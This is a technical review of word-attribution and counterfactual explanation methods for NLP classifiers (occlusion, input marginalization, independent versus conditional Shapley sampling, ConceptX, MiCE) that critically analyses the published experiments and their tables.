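*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) argues for the method using an imaginary sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", which the classifier labels negative. Deleting any other word that the grammar requires would have the same effect, so all such words in a positive review would get high scores, whether or not they expressed an opinion. In a negative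 review, deleting the same words might change nothing. The scores would therefore reflect how the classifier treats grammar. The paper considers this problem especially difficult for text because language models increasingly represent syntax.

Harbecke and Alt's main example is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labels negative. Of the seven methods they compared, only their own two give "forced" a high score. The table shows some of the words BERT predicted in place of "forced".

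| Substitute for "forced" | Times drawn out of 100 | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.0001 |

With "warm" or "beautiful" in first place, the classifier labels the review positive even though it still ends in "thoroughly condescending". So "forced" matters relative to the words that could have replaced it. Deleting it, however, leaves enough negative words to make the label negative. The table also shows a weakness of the sampler. Its most frequent choice produces "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which few reviewers would write. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce text that is ungrammatical, or grammatical but senseless for the task.

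Averaging can also hide large effects. If the original output is 0.5, and half the substitutes raise it to 1 while the other half lower it to 0, the word scores zero. Harbecke and Alt therefore offer a second measure, the standard deviation of the outputs across substitutes, which would be 0.5 here. It doesn't depend on the original word, and shows how much the choice of word at that position can affect the output.

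Harbecke and Alt then measured how closely scores from sampling matched scores from deletion. The average correlation within a text was 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, a collection of sentences that a classifier must label as grammatical or ungrammatical. Sampling and deletion should differ most on CoLA, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical and a fluent substitute usually doesn't. The correlations show that sampling gives different explanations, but not that its explanations are better. Harbecke and Alt didn't test faithfulness, and they argue that theory rather than experiment should justify an explanation method.

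### A test that favoured the method

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' result but questioned what it meant, because input marginalization and the test on which it did best both fill gaps with words from BERT. They added a comparison with plain deletion, which the original study lacked, and ran a second version of the test that deletes the top-scored words instead of replacing them.

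The experiments used BERT classifiers for SST-2 and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Texts and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test replaces words using BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
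| e-SNLI, test replaces words using BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Input marginalization ranked first in every test that used substitutes from BERT. In every test that deleted words, deletion ranked first and input marginalization ranked last. When Pham and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with substitutes from RoBERTa, each of the two methods again ranked first in the test that removed words the same way it did.

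A match gives an advantage because the method and the test then measure the effect of the same alteration. Pham and colleagues point out that the same bias affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The deletion test is biased too, so neither test can establish whether input marginalization is worse than deletion.

Pham and colleagues simplified the method by averaging over BERT's ten most likely words instead of all those above the threshold. On SST-2, the simplified and original versions had similar areas under the deletion curve (0.473 and 0.478). But their attribution scores had an average correlation of only 0.72, so the results below may not hold exactly for the original method.

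### Other measures

For a fairer comparison, Pham and colleagues first used the retraining approach of Hooker and colleagues. They removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of words from every SST-2 text, trained five new classifiers on the altered texts and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the removed words carried more information about the label, so the explanation was better.

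| Scores used to choose the words | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 74.6% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Input marginalization | 76.2% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| Random | 89.2% | 87.8% | 85.6% |

Both methods did far better than random choice. Deletion did significantly better than sampling at 10% (p = 0.037), but the other two differences between them were not statistically significant. When the test was repeated with BERT replacing the chosen words, none of the three differences was significant. One p-value of 0.037 in six comparisons is weak evidence that deletion is better, and the six results together do not support the claim that sampling is better.

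The second measure was how well the selected words matched those that annotators had marked as important. The datasets were SST, e-SNLI and MultiRC, which has questions about paragraphs and about 299 tokens per example. The table shows F1, which combines the share of selected words that annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. A higher F1 means closer agreement.

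| Texts | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by at least two annotators | 0.524 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by three annotators | 0.457 | 0.521 |
| MultiRC | 0.093 | 0.232 |

Deletion does better largely because it finds more of the marked words. On SST, it found 61% of them, while input marginalization found 52% but was more precise (0.513 against 0.476). These results measure the plausibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness.

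Pham and colleagues gave the classifiers' last layer random weights, much as Zafar and colleagues did, and checked how much the scores changed. Faithful scores should change a lot. On SST-2, a word's score changed by an average of 0.31 with input marginalization and 0.46 with deletion. On e-SNLI, the averages were 0.16 and 0.26. Fewer scores also changed sign with input marginalization than with deletion, 62% against 71% on SST-2 and 50% against 56% on e-SNLI. The sign changes are less informative, because two unrelated sets of scores would disagree in sign about half the time if positive and negative scores were equally common.

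### Predictable words

Pham and colleagues trace this insensitivity to words that BERT can guess. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". Nearly all the weight in the average goes to the original text, so "hot" gets a score near zero. They randomized the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

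The arithmetic is simple when the score is a difference in probability, as in Harbecke and Alt's version. Let $p$ be BERT's probability for the original word and $m$ the average output over all the other candidates. Then

$$a_i = f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,m\big] = (1-p)\big(f(x) - m\big).$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the score of any word that BERT can predict, however strongly the classifier depends on that word. When Pham and colleagues masked single words, BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. The average probability of these correct predictions was at least 0.81. At a probability of 0.81, a word's score would be at most 0.19.

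That limit doesn't apply to Kim and colleagues' log-odds scores. Suppose the classifier's original output is 0.999, BERT restores the original word with a probability of 0.81, and every other candidate lowers the output to zero. The average output falls by about 0.19, to 0.81, but the odds fall from 999 to about 4, which gives a score of 7.9. A predictable word can therefore get a large score if the classifier's original output is very close to 1 and the other candidates bring it close to zero. The log-odds formula doesn't guarantee the near-zero scores that the method produced for "hot air balloons".

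Leaving the original word out of the average would prevent the shrinkage, but Pham and colleagues conclude that the remaining substitutes would themselves be out-of-distribution, which is the problem sampling was meant to solve. In "hot air balloons", for example, BERT's next choice after "hot" is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. They suggest scoring phrases instead of single words. If "hot air balloons" is removed as a whole, BERT can't use one of its words to guess the others.

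### When more words are missing

Sampling may also bring little benefit because deleting one word lowers accuracy only slightly. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, deletion lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC, while replacing the word using BERT lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. LIME removes about half the words in each sample, which lowered accuracy by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points, so fluent substitutes could help it more.

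Pham and colleagues therefore changed LIME so that it replaced each missing word with BERT's likeliest guess. Averaging over many candidates would have taken too long. They then repeated the retraining test on SST-2:

| How the test removes the top-scored words | Share removed | Accuracy with ordinary LIME | Accuracy with BERT substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Deletion | 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
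| Deletion | 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Replacement using BERT | 10% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| Replacement using BERT | 20% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| Replacement using BERT | 30% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Accuracy was lower with BERT substitutes in all six comparisons, and in three more that used a version of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2. The shared use of BERT can't explain the results in the first three rows, since that test deletes words as ordinary LIME does. The largest gap, in the third row, needs some caution because the classifiers retrained with ordinary LIME's choices did better after losing 30% of the words than after losing 20%. This suggests that something other than the remaining words helped them. The pattern of deletions may have revealed the label.

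Using BERT substitutes didn't improve agreement with human annotators. On SST, F1 was 0.557 with them and 0.568 with ordinary LIME. So the case for sampling is stronger when many words are missing, but it depends on one kind of test, one dataset and BERT-era classifiers.

Sampling also becomes harder as more words are removed. Harbecke and Alt warn that the language model's errors could grow, and Kim and colleagues limited their test to 20% of tokens because BERT had learned to fill gaps in mostly intact sentences. This may be one reason why sampled substitutes reduced accuracy so much in Hase and colleagues' experiments, which removed up to 80% of tokens.

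### Should the substitute fit the remaining words?

The problem with "hot" in "hot air balloons" would remain even if BERT were a perfect language model, because the substitute depends on the words that stay in the text.

A model outputs 1 if a text contains "San" and 0 if it doesn't. In the text being explained, only the words "San Francisco" receive scores. Conditional sampling chooses substitutes based on the remaining words, so if only "San" is removed, the sampler restores it with probability 0.98. If both words are removed, it produces "San" with probability 0.10, the base rate for this position. Independent sampling ignores the remaining scored word and uses 0.10 in both cases.

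| Words kept | Average output, conditional sampling | Average output, independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| San, Francisco | 1 | 1 |
| San | 1 | 1 |
| Francisco | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Shapley values under conditional sampling are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{San}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.98)+(1-0.10)\big] = 0.46\\
\phi_{\text{Francisco}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-1)+(0.98-0.10)\big] = 0.44
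\end{aligned}
$$

and under independent sampling they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{San}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.10)+(1-0.10)\big] = 0.90\\
\phi_{\text{Francisco}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-1)+(0.10-0.10)\big] = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Both pairs add up to 0.90. Independent sampling assigns all of that total to "San", the word the model uses, while conditional sampling assigns almost half of it to "Francisco", which the model does not use. This happens because "San" is nearly certain to be present when "Francisco" is.

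Harbecke and Alt's method, leave-one-out with conditional sampling, gives "San" a score of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 and "Francisco" a score of 0, so a reader would conclude that neither word mattered.

The disagreement shrinks as the two words become less closely connected. If $r$ is the probability that the sampler restores "San" when "Francisco" remains, and $b$ is the base rate, conditional sampling gives "Francisco" a Shapley value of $(r-b)/2$. This is zero only if the presence of "Francisco" doesn't change the probability of "San". Sarpong and Commey give the general rule that the two kinds of sampling are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence almost never are.

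### The case for independent sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent sampling is right in principle, even when conditional sampling is feasible. Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who sees "Francisco" in a text learns that "San" is probably there too, but typing "Francisco" into the model's input changes only that word. An attribution should measure the effect of the inputs on the output, so it should treat each kept feature as set rather than observed. The other features then keep their usual distribution, regardless of the kept features' values.

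Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. Only the entered numbers cause the output, and anyone can change them one at a time, so this argument doesn't require a theory of how the features influence one another in the world.

In their version of independence, the missing features don't depend on the features that remain, but they still depend on each other, so the missing words aren't drawn separately. If "hot" stays and "air balloons" is missing, the substitute could be any two words that commonly occur together, such as "of the".

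They give an example much like "San Francisco". Two features are always equal, each is 1 with probability 0.5, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, conditional sampling gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25, while independent sampling gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. The second feature's score of 0.25 seems to violate the rule that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to the table of averages $v(S)$, not to the model. Under conditional sampling, keeping the second feature changes the average because it reveals the first feature's value.

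They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of people's movements. Independent sampling came closer to the correct scores. But they defined the correct score as the feature's weight times the distance of the feature's value from its mean, which is exactly what independent sampling gives for a linear model. Conditional sampling could match it only when the features were unrelated or by coincidence. The experiments show how much the two methods' scores can differ, but the choice between them still depends on the argument about setting values.

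### The case for staying close to the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional sampling. Independent sampling combines pieces of different examples, and the result usually lies outside the data manifold, the part of the input space where real data lie. The model never learned what to output there, so the scores depend on behaviour that training did not control.

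Their clearest test uses artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the data points, all the features are noisy copies of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are copies of the opposite value. A tree-based model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the first five features. With independent sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. Explanations that used conditional sampling failed far less often.

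The failures occur because the removal rule combines features from different data points. If the hidden value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, the result is a mixture of zeros and ones, which looks like an outlier. The rule therefore creates the kind of outlier that the explanation is supposed to explain. These results are stronger evidence than the linear experiments, because Frye and colleagues based the correct answer on how they had generated the data, not on either formula.

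Another experiment shows how independent sampling can hide a bias. A neural network was trained on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was then trained further with a penalty for any change in output when the recorded sex was switched. The new network had the same accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Independent sampling gave sex an importance of zero in the new network, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks.

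Zero would be the right score here under Janzing and colleagues' argument, since the penalty had taught the network to ignore the entry for sex. Frye and colleagues consider it misleading because the predictions barely changed. The network can presumably work out sex from the other entries. A zero score correctly indicates that changing the entry would not change the output, but it doesn't show that the network treats men and women alike.

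Frye and colleagues point out that conditional sampling always gives the same explanation for two models that behave identically on real data. Suppose that "San" and "Francisco" only ever appeared together, and that a second model responded to "Francisco" instead of "San". Conditional sampling would give both words 0.45 in both models. That is enough for someone who cares only about outputs on ordinary text, where the models never differ, but it doesn't show which word each model uses.

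As a model becomes more accurate, its conditional scores describe the data more than the model. Frye and colleagues showed this on survey data about drug use. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional scores of a single model that used all ten features. Frye and colleagues see this as a strength, since the scores show which features carry information about the label. A critic could reply that the scores therefore explain the survey data rather than the model.

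### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither independent nor conditional sampling is right in general. Independent sampling gives credit only to features the model uses, which makes it true to the model, while conditional sampling is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information.

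Their example of the first is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent sampling. As in the tests that Pham and colleagues criticised, the method matched the test, because in a linear model like this one the independent score is exactly the effect, on the log-odds scale, of resetting a feature to its average. The result is still relevant to the applicant, who needs to know what would change the bank's decision.

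Applicants can't always change one feature alone, since a new job may alter both income and place of residence. For such cases, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, using knowledge of how features cause one another to divide a feature's total effect on the prediction into direct and indirect parts. This method works less well for text, where a writer usually chooses a name like "San Francisco" as a whole and "San" doesn't cause "Francisco".

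For the second use, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to select one gene from a group of correlated genes and ignore the rest. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes the model had ignored. A biologist looking for genes to test would want this, since the model is only a tool for studying the disease. Another solution they found was to fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

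Conditional scores also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the scores of the other features fell. They suggest using this effect to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. But they conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations, where the goal is to understand the model itself.

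### What this means for text

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) describes the choice between independent and conditional sampling as an ongoing debate, and notes that conditional Shapley values require averages that are hard to estimate. Estimating them is easier for text, because a pretrained language model already predicts which words are likely to fill a gap. Independent sampling is also especially harmful for text, because a random word in the middle of a sentence usually produces nonsense, whereas a random value for someone's age is still a possible age.

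Kim and colleagues tried something close to independent sampling. In one variant, they set each substitute's probability to its frequency in the training data, regardless of the surrounding words. They judged the explanations slightly clearer than when all words were equally likely, but still misleading. They based this on whether the highlighted words looked sensible, which doesn't show whether the scores were less faithful.

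The "San Francisco" model makes independent sampling look better than it would be in practice, because its rule gives a definite answer for any string of words. A real classifier might give an arbitrary output for "of Francisco", and that output would then be part of the score of "San".

Ordinary sentences can sometimes separate the two words without this problem. "San Diego" contains "San" without "Francisco", and "Francisco called his sister" contains "Francisco" without "San". If the model outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second, it depends on "San". Conditional sampling gives such cases almost no weight, because a sampler that restores "San" 98% of the time leaves 2% for everything else. A person can test these cases directly by choosing the substitute.

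## Neutral words and antonyms as substitutes

A sampler picks substitutes that are likely in the word's position, while a person can choose one to make a particular comparison. Deleting a word shows what the model does without it. Replacing it with a neutral word shows what its particular meaning adds, and replacing it with an antonym shows how the output changes when the meaning is reversed.

### One prompt, three comparisons

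To study gender bias, Amara and colleagues built 240 prompts that combine a general request with "You are a woman" or "You are a man", such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." Suppose a user wants to know how much "woman" affects whether a chat model mentions empathy, and runs each version of this prompt many times. The figures for this example are invented.

| Version | Share of answers that mention empathy | Score of "woman" |
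|---|---|---|
| "You are a woman." | 0.60 | |
| "You are a." | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| "You are a person." | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| "You are a man." | 0.25 | +0.35 |

The antonym score of 0.35 is the neutral score of 0.20 plus the 0.15 difference between "person" and "man". If the model assumed that anyone asking about CEOs was a man, "person" and "man" would produce the same answers, so the two scores would be equal.

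An antonym can also hide an effect. Suppose a second model mentions empathy in 60% of its answers to women and to men, but in only 40% of its answers to "a person", because any mention of gender makes its advice more personal. Replacing "woman" with "man" then gives a score of 0, while replacing it with "person" gives 0.20. Someone checking for unequal treatment needs the first score, and someone asking whether the word affects the answer at all needs the second.

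The deletion score is the hardest to interpret because it may partly reflect the effect of the incomplete sentence "You are a." "You are a person" has a milder version of the same problem, since it is grammatical but people rarely write it.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025), which measures whether language models explain their own answers faithfully, makes a similar distinction for whole concepts. An auxiliary model writes some questions that change the concept's value and others that omit the information about it.

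### No word is neutral for every task

"Person" is neutral in a test of gender bias because it doesn't specify a gender, but it would be as informative as "woman" in a test of whether a model recognises that it is addressing a human. Whether a word is neutral therefore depends on the output the user measures, as well as on the model and the surrounding text.

Amara and colleagues acknowledge that semantic neutrality is ambiguous. They ask GPT-4o mini, a small chat model from OpenAI, for replacements that weaken each word's meaning, keep the grammar correct and aren't synonyms. Their instructions give the example of replacing "Describe" with "Mention". Neither word expresses an opinion, but a chat model told to mention something may give a much shorter answer.

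The table puts some of their published replacements back into the original film-review phrases.

| Original | Neutral substitutes | Antonym substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| hide new secretions from the parental units | display various items from the related groups | reveal old absences from the childless individuals |
| a depressed fifteen-year-old's suicidal poetry | a neutral fifteen-thing-object's creative writing | a happy fifteen-eighteen-young's hopeful prose |
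| lend some dignity to a dumb story | give some object to a silly narrative | borrow some indignity to a smart truth |
| contains no wit, only labored gags | holds no element, only strained items | lacks no dullness, only effortless compliments |

Several neutral substitutes aren't neutral. "Display" is nearly the opposite of "hide", and the neutral and antonym lists both give "restricted" for "uninhibited". "Silly" is nearly a synonym of "dumb", despite the instructions, so replacing "dumb" with it will barely change a sentiment score, and "dumb" will look unimportant. Input marginalization had the same problem with "hot air balloons", where the sampler kept restoring the original word.

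Replacing one word at a time doesn't guarantee correct grammar either, as the second row shows. These sentences are the extreme case, in which every scored word is missing, but Shapley-style methods also use heavily altered texts.

The last row shows a problem specific to antonyms. Replacing every word in a text with its opposite doesn't necessarily reverse its meaning. "Contains no wit" is a criticism, and replacing "wit" with "dullness" turns it into praise. But replacing "contains" with "lacks" as well gives "lacks no dullness", which is a criticism again.

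### Words without an opposite

Many words have no antonym. One example is "steroids", which appears in a prompt about whether steroids are safe for women, one of the prompts Amara and colleagues use to test harmful answers. They take antonyms from the ConceptNet database and substitute a random word when it has no entry. The score for "steroids" then depends on a word the user didn't choose, and another random word could give a different score.

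Leaving such words unscored would be more transparent. A user could also compare a word with another from the same category, such as "steroids" with "vitamins", much as Miglani and colleagues compare one city with another. The score then has a clear meaning, as long as the explanation names the word used for comparison.

Some words have several opposites. The opposite of "old" is "new" for a car and "young" for a person, so a database lookup that ignores context can pick the wrong one.

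### ConceptX

The method that Amara and colleagues propose, ConceptX, scores the words of a prompt to a chat model. It samples subsets of the words and averages the results in the same way as TokenSHAP, so it has the same loose relation to the Shapley value. Its other steps are:

1. Extract the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and match them to ConceptNet, a network of over 8 million words and phrases. The number of links an entry has serves as a measure of how much meaning the word carries. ConceptX can keep only the richest words but normally keeps them all.
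2. Build a prompt for each subset. Variant *r* removes the missing words, variant *n* uses neutral substitutes from GPT-4o mini, and variant *a* uses antonyms. Function words such as "the" and "of" always stay.
3. Convert the chat model's answer to each prompt into a vector that represents the meaning, and measure its cosine similarity to the vector of a target text.

The target is usually the model's original answer. It can also be a reference text, such as a stereotyped answer, or a single word such as "harmful".

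### Results on sentiment

Amara and colleagues' experiments change words in two separate steps. ConceptX first removes or replaces words to compute the scores. The researchers then edit the prompt by deleting the top-scored word or replacing it with an antonym, regardless of which ConceptX variant produced the scores.

In the sentiment experiment, they applied this to film-review phrases from SST-2 and measured how much the edit changed the predicted probability of the sentiment. An explanation counts as better if the change is larger.

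| How the top word was chosen | Word deleted, Gemma-3-4B | Word deleted, Mistral-7B | Antonym, Gemma-3-4B | Antonym, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.199 | 0.201 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.406 | 0.286 |
| ConceptX, removal (*r*) | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| ConceptX, neutral words (*n*) | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.327 | 0.321 |
| ConceptX, antonyms (*a*) | 0.297 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.283 |
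| Named by GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.484 | 0.482 |

Among the ConceptX variants, antonyms did best for Gemma, neutral words for Mistral, and removal for LLaMA-3-3B and GPT-4o mini. On a second dataset of informal posts, antonyms did best for LLaMA and Gemma, and removal for GPT-4o mini. Some of the gaps are tiny. For Mistral with deletion, *n* beat *r* by 0.006, while the result for *n* had a standard deviation of 0.014 across three random samples of the data.

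The experiment provides little evidence about faithfulness, because a separate RoBERTa classifier measured the change in sentiment. A word scores well if it affects RoBERTa's sentiment prediction, whether or not Gemma or Mistral relied on it. That explains how GPT-4o mini could score best by naming the word most responsible for the sentiment, without any information about how Gemma or Mistral had processed the text.

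### Results on harmful prompts

The second experiment used 1,113 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from Mistral-7B. With unedited prompts, the attack success rate (the share of answers that a judging model labelled unsafe) was 0.463. Amara and colleagues didn't report the antonym variant for this test.

| How the top word was chosen | Success rate, word deleted | Success rate, antonym |
|---|---|---|
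| At random | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| ConceptX, removal (*r*) | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| ConceptX, neutral words (*n*) | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| Named by GPT-4o mini | 0.233 | 0.278 |

Removing words beat replacing them with neutral ones by about four points when the edit deleted the top word, but the two methods were practically equal when the edit replaced it with an antonym. Pham and colleagues found a similar advantage when a method and its test remove words in the same way.

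If the model answers safely after a word is deleted, that doesn't show that the word caused the original harmful answer. Deleting "theft" from a prompt about common tactics used in identity theft leaves a request for "common tactics used in identity", which makes no sense, so the model can't give harmful instructions for it. Even deleting a random word lowered the success rate by eight points. Amara and colleagues think deletion worked better than antonyms because harmful prompts depend on nouns, many of which have no antonym. When a word had no antonym, the edit replaced it with a random word, which often left the harmful intent intact.

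### Where the gain over TokenSHAP comes from

Both methods compared answers by their vectors in these experiments, so ConceptX differed from TokenSHAP only in ignoring function words and, in variants *n* and *a*, replacing missing words. Variant *r* isolates the first difference because it deletes words, as TokenSHAP does, but scores only content words. On the harmful prompts with deletion, scoring only content words lowered the success rate from 0.312 to 0.242, and adding neutral substitutes raised it to 0.281. The gain over TokenSHAP in this test therefore came from the restriction to content words.

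The same restriction complicates the gender-bias results. ConceptX ranked "woman" or "man" first or second in over half the prompts for each of three models, while TokenSHAP did so in under a tenth. But "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." has only about four content words, so a random ranking of them would put "woman" in the top two half the time. A random ranking of all eight words would do so a quarter of the time. TokenSHAP did worse than chance, so the shorter list can't explain the whole difference, but ConceptX's figure is less impressive than it looks. A high rank is also correct only if the answer depended on gender, which the experiment didn't establish for each prompt.

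In a separate faithfulness test that fills gaps with ellipses, ConceptX clearly outperformed TokenSHAP only when the test kept more than half the words. Amara and colleagues suggest that at that point ConceptX had included all the content words, while TokenSHAP was still missing some.

ConceptX ignores function words, so in "The film is not bad" it would score "bad" but probably not "not". Amara and colleagues list negation as a limitation and suggest that it explains why TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on sentiment for Gemma and GPT-4o mini.

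### The case for fluent substitutes

These experiments don't refute the argument for replacing words, because they mostly test whether the top-scored word is useful to edit, not whether the scores are accurate. A chat model given "Describe the ideal of a leader" may fill in the missing word or reply with a question about it. Replacing "qualities" with "aspects" keeps the request complete, so the model's answer is more likely to reflect the change in meaning. Earlier results also support replacing words. Text from trained editors seldom crossed the out-of-distribution threshold for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, and BERT substitutes improved LIME in Pham and colleagues' retraining test.

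Substitutes also suit the way people explain things. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) cites research in psychology and philosophy finding that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. An explanation of why a model answered "by train" rather than "on foot" may differ from an explanation of why it didn't answer "by car". Deleting a word doesn't specify which alternative the user has in mind.

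### Editors that look for a change in the prediction

MiCE searches for a small edit to a text that changes a classifier's answer to a chosen alternative. Ross and colleagues first train T5, a text-generating model, to fill gaps in a text so that it matches a given label. They place the gaps at the tokens to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. To explain a prediction, they mask part of the text, give the trained T5 the alternative label and let it fill the gaps. They try different amounts of masking to find the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer to that label.

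Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built on RoBERTa, a BERT-generation model. MiCE changed the prediction for every IMDB film review tested and for 91.5% of the reading-comprehension questions, altering on average 17.3% of the words in the reviews and 33.1% in the questions. The edited texts were about as predictable to a second language model as the originals, which Ross and colleagues take as evidence that the edits stay in-distribution.

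Replacing a word can reveal an influence that deleting it could miss. In one positive review that ended with the rating "7/10", MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", and the classifier labelled the review negative although the text was still full of praise. Deleting the rating would have left only the praise, so leave-one-out might well have given "7/10" a low score. Ross and colleagues also examined 902 reviews in which a very small edit was enough to change the label. In edits towards a negative label, the tokens MiCE removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", so the classifier had apparently learned to rely on ratings.

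But the edited review may still be out-of-distribution. Few people write a glowing review and then give the film 4/10, so the classifier had probably seen few such combinations in training, even though each part looks normal on its own.

An edit may also include words that aren't important. Ross and colleagues would like edits in which no smaller part changes the prediction, but their search can't guarantee this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) likewise uses "minimal" to mean that an edit preserves more of the original, without claiming it is the smallest possible. Other edits may work equally well. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words they had changed.

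*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) divides credit for an edit among its substitutions, such as "7/10" → "4/10". Each substitution gets a Shapley value, which measures what it adds when combined with other substitutions. The feature being scored is the substitution rather than the original word, so each score is tied to a specific replacement.

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates edits without using the classifier. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of original and edited sentences. Users can request a type of edit, such as negation or deletion, and mark its position with a blank. To explain a classifier, users keep the edits that change its prediction most. These edits are extreme cases, so they don't show the typical effect of changing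 a word.

*AutoCAD* (2022) points out that Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label, so people still have to label its output. When *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used it to change references to sensitive attributes, some results still contained the words "BLANK" or "EMPTY".

Language models can now write such edits. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) has a model replace a masked word with a word or short phrase that reverses the sentiment of the whole review, and uses the result to score the word's importance. The score is hard to interpret because the replacement can add sentiment of its own. In "The film is good", replacing "film" with "first minute, unlike the rest," makes the review negative, but this doesn't mean that "film" had made it positive.

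### Changing one concept at a time

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, fix the intended change in advance instead of searching for one that alters the prediction. They tell a language model which concept to change and which related concepts to keep. In one example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The effect of the change is

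$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(\tilde{x}_k) - f(x),$$

where $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_K$ are different rewrites of the text $x$ that make the same change. The sign is the reverse of an attribution's, because the formula subtracts the original output from the altered one.

Gat and colleagues tested this on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten one concept at a time. They compared the effect of each model-written edit with that of the human edit. The average error was 0.30 for ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt, against 0.52 for the best matching method, which looks for an existing review with the desired value of the concept. Averaging over ten rewrites lowered ChatGPT's error to 0.28 and lowered the error of a T5 model trained on human edits from 0.28 to 0.24. Averaging over several suitable words could similarly reduce the error of neutral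 or antonym substitutes.

A newer benchmark reversed the ranking. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated nurses' interviews, medical posts and personal statements from explicit causal models. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, let the change affect the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o regenerate the text with the same persona and template. Changing an applicant's gender could therefore also change their education or work experience. Across five explained models, the average error was 0.55 for model-written edits and 0.34 for the best matching method. The edits ordered pairs of effects correctly 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would, compared with 74% for matching.

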